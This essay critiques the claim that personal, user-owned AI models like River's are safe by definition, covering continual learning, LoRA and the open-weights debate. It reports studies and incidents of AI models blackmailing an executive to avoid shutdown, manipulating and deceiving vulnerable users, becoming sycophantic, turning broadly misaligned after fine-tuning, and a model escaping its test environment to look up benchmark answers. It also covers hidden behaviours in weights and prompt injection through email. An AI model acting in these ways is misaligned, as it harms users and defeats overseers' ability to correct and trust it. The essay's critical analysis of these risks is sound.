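The Future of Life Institute's statement goes much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Babuschkin did not mention this proposal or discuss regulation in the August interview, where he talked about superintelligent systems as something governments and corporations might one day use. In *Igor Babuschkin + Founders of Legora, Factory, Fireworks AI, Etched & Crosby*, Renbarger (2026) announced him as a speaker, alongside Amodei, at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco on 12 November. No transcript of a talk by him appears to be public.

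His statements create a difficulty for anyone who wants to slow down. He wants more strong competitors, and American open models "much better than the ones coming out of China". Pacing the Frontier identifies competition between companies and countries as the reason nobody can slow down alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew the opposite lesson from the same rivalry, telling reporters, "We can't pause", because China would not. Babuschkin hasn't drawn either conclusion. For now River mostly adapts other developers' models, which adds little to the race at the frontier. That could change, since he told General Catalyst that the company also intends to train its own.

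## Would AI that belongs to its user be safe?

Babuschkin's answer is yes, almost by definition. In the June 2026 post that introduced River, he argued that an AI that knows you, understands your goals and can be trusted to act for you is already aligned, so alignment and safety are not "separate problems to solve". Ten months earlier, he had called safety research critical.

There is a good case for part of this. An AI that a company rents out serves the company's aims as well as the user's, and the two can conflict. Babuschkin saw an example at xAI, when an employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused its owner of spreading misinformation. Stanciuc quotes him as wanting AI to feel as if it is "working for the person using it, not the lab that trained it". Someone who holds the weights of her own AI doesn't have to worry that a provider will withdraw it, change the views it expresses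 or use it to sell her things.

In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues more fully for a similar AI, a model trained to emulate one person's values and preferences. Gwern also calls such an AI trustworthy "by definition", and has a start-up to build it. Gwern argues partly that it would be more secure, because a model built around one person would have no reason to obey a stranger. An ordinary chatbot takes instructions from anyone, so an attacker can hide commands in an email it reads. Gwern's great-aunt stopped trusting herself with phone calls because of scams and now has her daughter screen them. Most people may need similar screening as AI-made fraud improves.

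Spreading AI among many owners also makes it harder for any one company or government to use it against the public. This protection is weaker if the personal AIs are all built on a few open models, because a flaw in one of those models would affect every AI built on it.

However, Gwern writes that personal AIs "cannot solve larger AI alignment problems" and are one layer in a society's defences, which means giving up the part of the claim that Babuschkin most needs.

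### How a correction would change the model

If a user asks for a less formal tone, most chatbot software may save a note and add it to later prompts, but the model's weights stay the same until the next update. Babuschkin wants continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new experience without forgetting what it knew. He told General Catalyst that researchers had pursued this throughout his ten years in the field, and that individuals can't yet shape a model this way.

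Babuschkin gave the example of a user who says, "be more casual, like we're friends". River would then start training that changes the weights, and he named two ways to do this.

The first is online reinforcement learning, which trains the model continuously on the user's reactions, much as a recommendation system learns from clicks. When the user welcomes some replies and corrects others, software converts those reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the welcome ones more likely. This takes many reactions, because a single one doesn't show whether the user liked the tone, the length or the answer.

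The other is on-policy self-distillation, which uses the instruction directly. In the usual procedure, two copies of the same model receive the same question, but only one, the teacher, also receives the instruction to be casual. The other copy, the student, writes the reply. At each word, software compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next words, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The method is called "on-policy" because the student trains on replies it wrote itself. Eventually the student writes casually without being asked.

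Suppose the student opens formally with probability 0.9 and casually with probability 0.1, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of each student probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the teacher's. Here it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.03. Because the teacher is the same model with an extra instruction, the method is better suited to changing the model's style than to adding knowledge.

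LoRA makes it practical to do such updates for one person. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers, and a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million of them. LoRA leaves that grid unchanged and trains two thin ones, such as 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. AReaL's *LoRA Reference*, the manual for a reinforcement learning tool, notes that this makes it practical to train models with more than 70 billion parameters on as few as eight graphics processors, and that only the small added part, called the adapter, has to be saved. Millions of people could therefore share one base model and each keep an adapter. An owner could also delete a bad adapter to get the original model back, which is a modest safety feature.

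### Can the owner trust it?

Babuschkin's definition includes the words "can be trusted", so any AI that meets it is safe by definition. But alignment researchers are still trying to make AI trustworthy, and the definition doesn't explain how to do that. He may have meant that teaching an AI to serve one person well is itself alignment work and will produce safety along the way. That could be true, but several experiments give reasons to doubt it.

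An AI can know a person well without being loyal to them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and laboratories have since replaced all of these models. Still, the models could attempt blackmail because they knew about the executive's private life, and a personal AI would know a great deal about its user's private life.

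Gwern's answer is for the AI to check with its owner often, asking when it is unsure, so that each correction stops it from repeating a mistake. Theory gives this some support. When a learner only copies recorded examples, a small error can take it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more, and the expected number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length. If an expert corrects the learner in the situations it reaches, the number can grow only in proportion to the length. But the expert has to know the right answer. A superintelligence would reason better than its owner about nearly everything, so the owner would often be unable to recognise its mistakes, let alone correct them. Babuschkin's claim is therefore much more plausible for an AI that drafts emails than for the superintelligence he expects.

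### Flattery

Another problem with online reinforcement learning is that people don't only approve of good work. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Simulated users are cruder than real ones, and the experiment was designed to find this failure. But a shared model learns from many people, most of whom might punish flattery, while a personal AI learns only from its owner. If she likes being told she is right, nobody else's feedback will correct for that.

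Self-distillation avoids some of this because it relies on a stated wish rather than repeated approval, but it may still have side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran an experiment close to Babuschkin's own example. They fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, then tested them on factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so an owner who relied on those benchmarks would miss the damage.

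A casual tone isn't quite the same as a warm one, and River might find a way to change one without changing the other. But a user who asks for an AI that talks like a friend presumably doesn't want worse medical advice, and she may be unable to tell if she is getting it. A company that offered this kind of training would need to check an updated model's accuracy as well as its tone.

### Harm to other people

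Even an AI that serves its owner perfectly could be dangerous to everyone else. A fraudster's loyal AI would help him commit fraud, and by Babuschkin's definition it would count as aligned.

Loyal machines may also make ordinary people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could delegate the report to a machine by setting a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, which let them cheat without asking for a lie. The researchers also found that language models were far more likely than human assistants to carry out instructions to cheat outright.

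The stakes were small, and safeguards aimed at the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Such safeguards protect other people only if the user can't switch them off, and River aims to give the user control. A society might reasonably let people own AI the way they own cars, with limits that owners may not remove. Babuschkin hasn't said whether he would accept such limits.

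Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original almost never did. The effect also appeared, less often, in open-weight models trained with LoRA. It largely disappeared when the examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class on security, so the model seems to have learned something about motive as well as programming. Few owners would train on such suspicious data, but the experiment shows a risk for continual learning because the damage appeared in behaviour unrelated to the training, where an owner would be unlikely to look for it.

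### What Moonshot did about hacking

Developers of open-weight models can reduce some of these risks before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to do this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters.

Its predecessor, K3, had shown why this might be needed. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined K3 for their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of its open-weight competitors, and it helped with attacks without refusing. In August, K3 also escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers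 online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises. It wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

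The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count. The released K3.1 Pro therefore scored lower than a model anyone could already download, while the uncut version scored higher, so Moonshot met its goal by this measure, at least among open models. Someone who wants help with an attack can still use either K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash.

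The cuts seem to have done little harm to the model's ordinary usefulness. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The comparison didn't include the uncut version, so it doesn't show how much coding skill the cuts removed. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also worse at helping defenders find them.

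Moonshot may have had other motives for restraint, since China had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware. The episode is still the best available example of what an open-weight developer can do, and it suggests that such precautions help only partly. Removing knowledge is more robust than training a model to refuse, but the new model was still more than twice as good at hacking as the old one. Removing knowledge is also a safeguard against misuse, and doesn't address the kind of behaviour K3 showed when it left its test environment.

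### Should the weights be public?

Babuschkin also has a philosophical reason for releasing weights. He told General Catalyst that models are "humanity's contribution" because they learn from everything people have written on the internet, and that the best way to share the benefits is to give the models away. He said that when River pre-trains its own model, everyone should get the weights.

The first half of this argument is appealing. If a model's abilities come from billions of people's writing, a few companies have a weak claim to all of the profit. But that doesn't mean the weights must be public. Cheap access or a tax on AI profits would also share the benefits, perhaps more evenly, since few people own a machine that can run a three-trillion-parameter model. The argument also leaves out the risks of releasing the weights, which everyone would share too.

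Microsoft's July 2026 open letter on open weights deals with safety more directly. It argues that outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that "openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety". The letter lists only organisations as signatories, so Babuschkin couldn't have signed it as an individual. River hadn't signed by early August, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did sign.

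Anthropic was notably absent from the signatories, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never wanted a ban on open weights. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Amodei disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest here, as many signatories do in cheap open models.

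Mowshowitz goes further and argues that nothing can make open-weight frontier models safe, because users can easily remove their restrictions. Against Babuschkin's argument about power, he expects that if anyone could run a model capable of great harm, governments would respond with heavy surveillance, leaving people less free than if the developer had kept the weights private. He accepts that open models are reasonable below some level of capability, which has turned out to be higher than he expected. He also notes that a company can let researchers study a model's internals without publishing it, which would provide some of the transparency sought in the letter.

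Babuschkin worries that somebody might have hidden behaviours in the weights of Chinese models, which is a problem for his definition of safety. A user's personal AI built on such a model could work well for years and still contain something she never agreed to. Because she owns the weights, she could hire someone to inspect them, which a closed model wouldn't allow, but nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviours with confidence by examining the weights. LoRA wouldn't reliably remove them either, since it leaves the original weights in place. His proposed remedy is better American open models. She would still have to trust the developer, though for many buyers an American one may be an improvement.

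River doesn't appear to have published a safety policy. It could enforce one more easily than Moonshot could, because its customers train their models on infrastructure that River manages. It could screen the training data, refuse some customers, and test each model for accuracy and harmful behaviour before handing it over. River would lose much of that control if personal AI moved onto the hardware it is developing, which Stanciuc describes as a way to let the AI "sit close to the person it serves".
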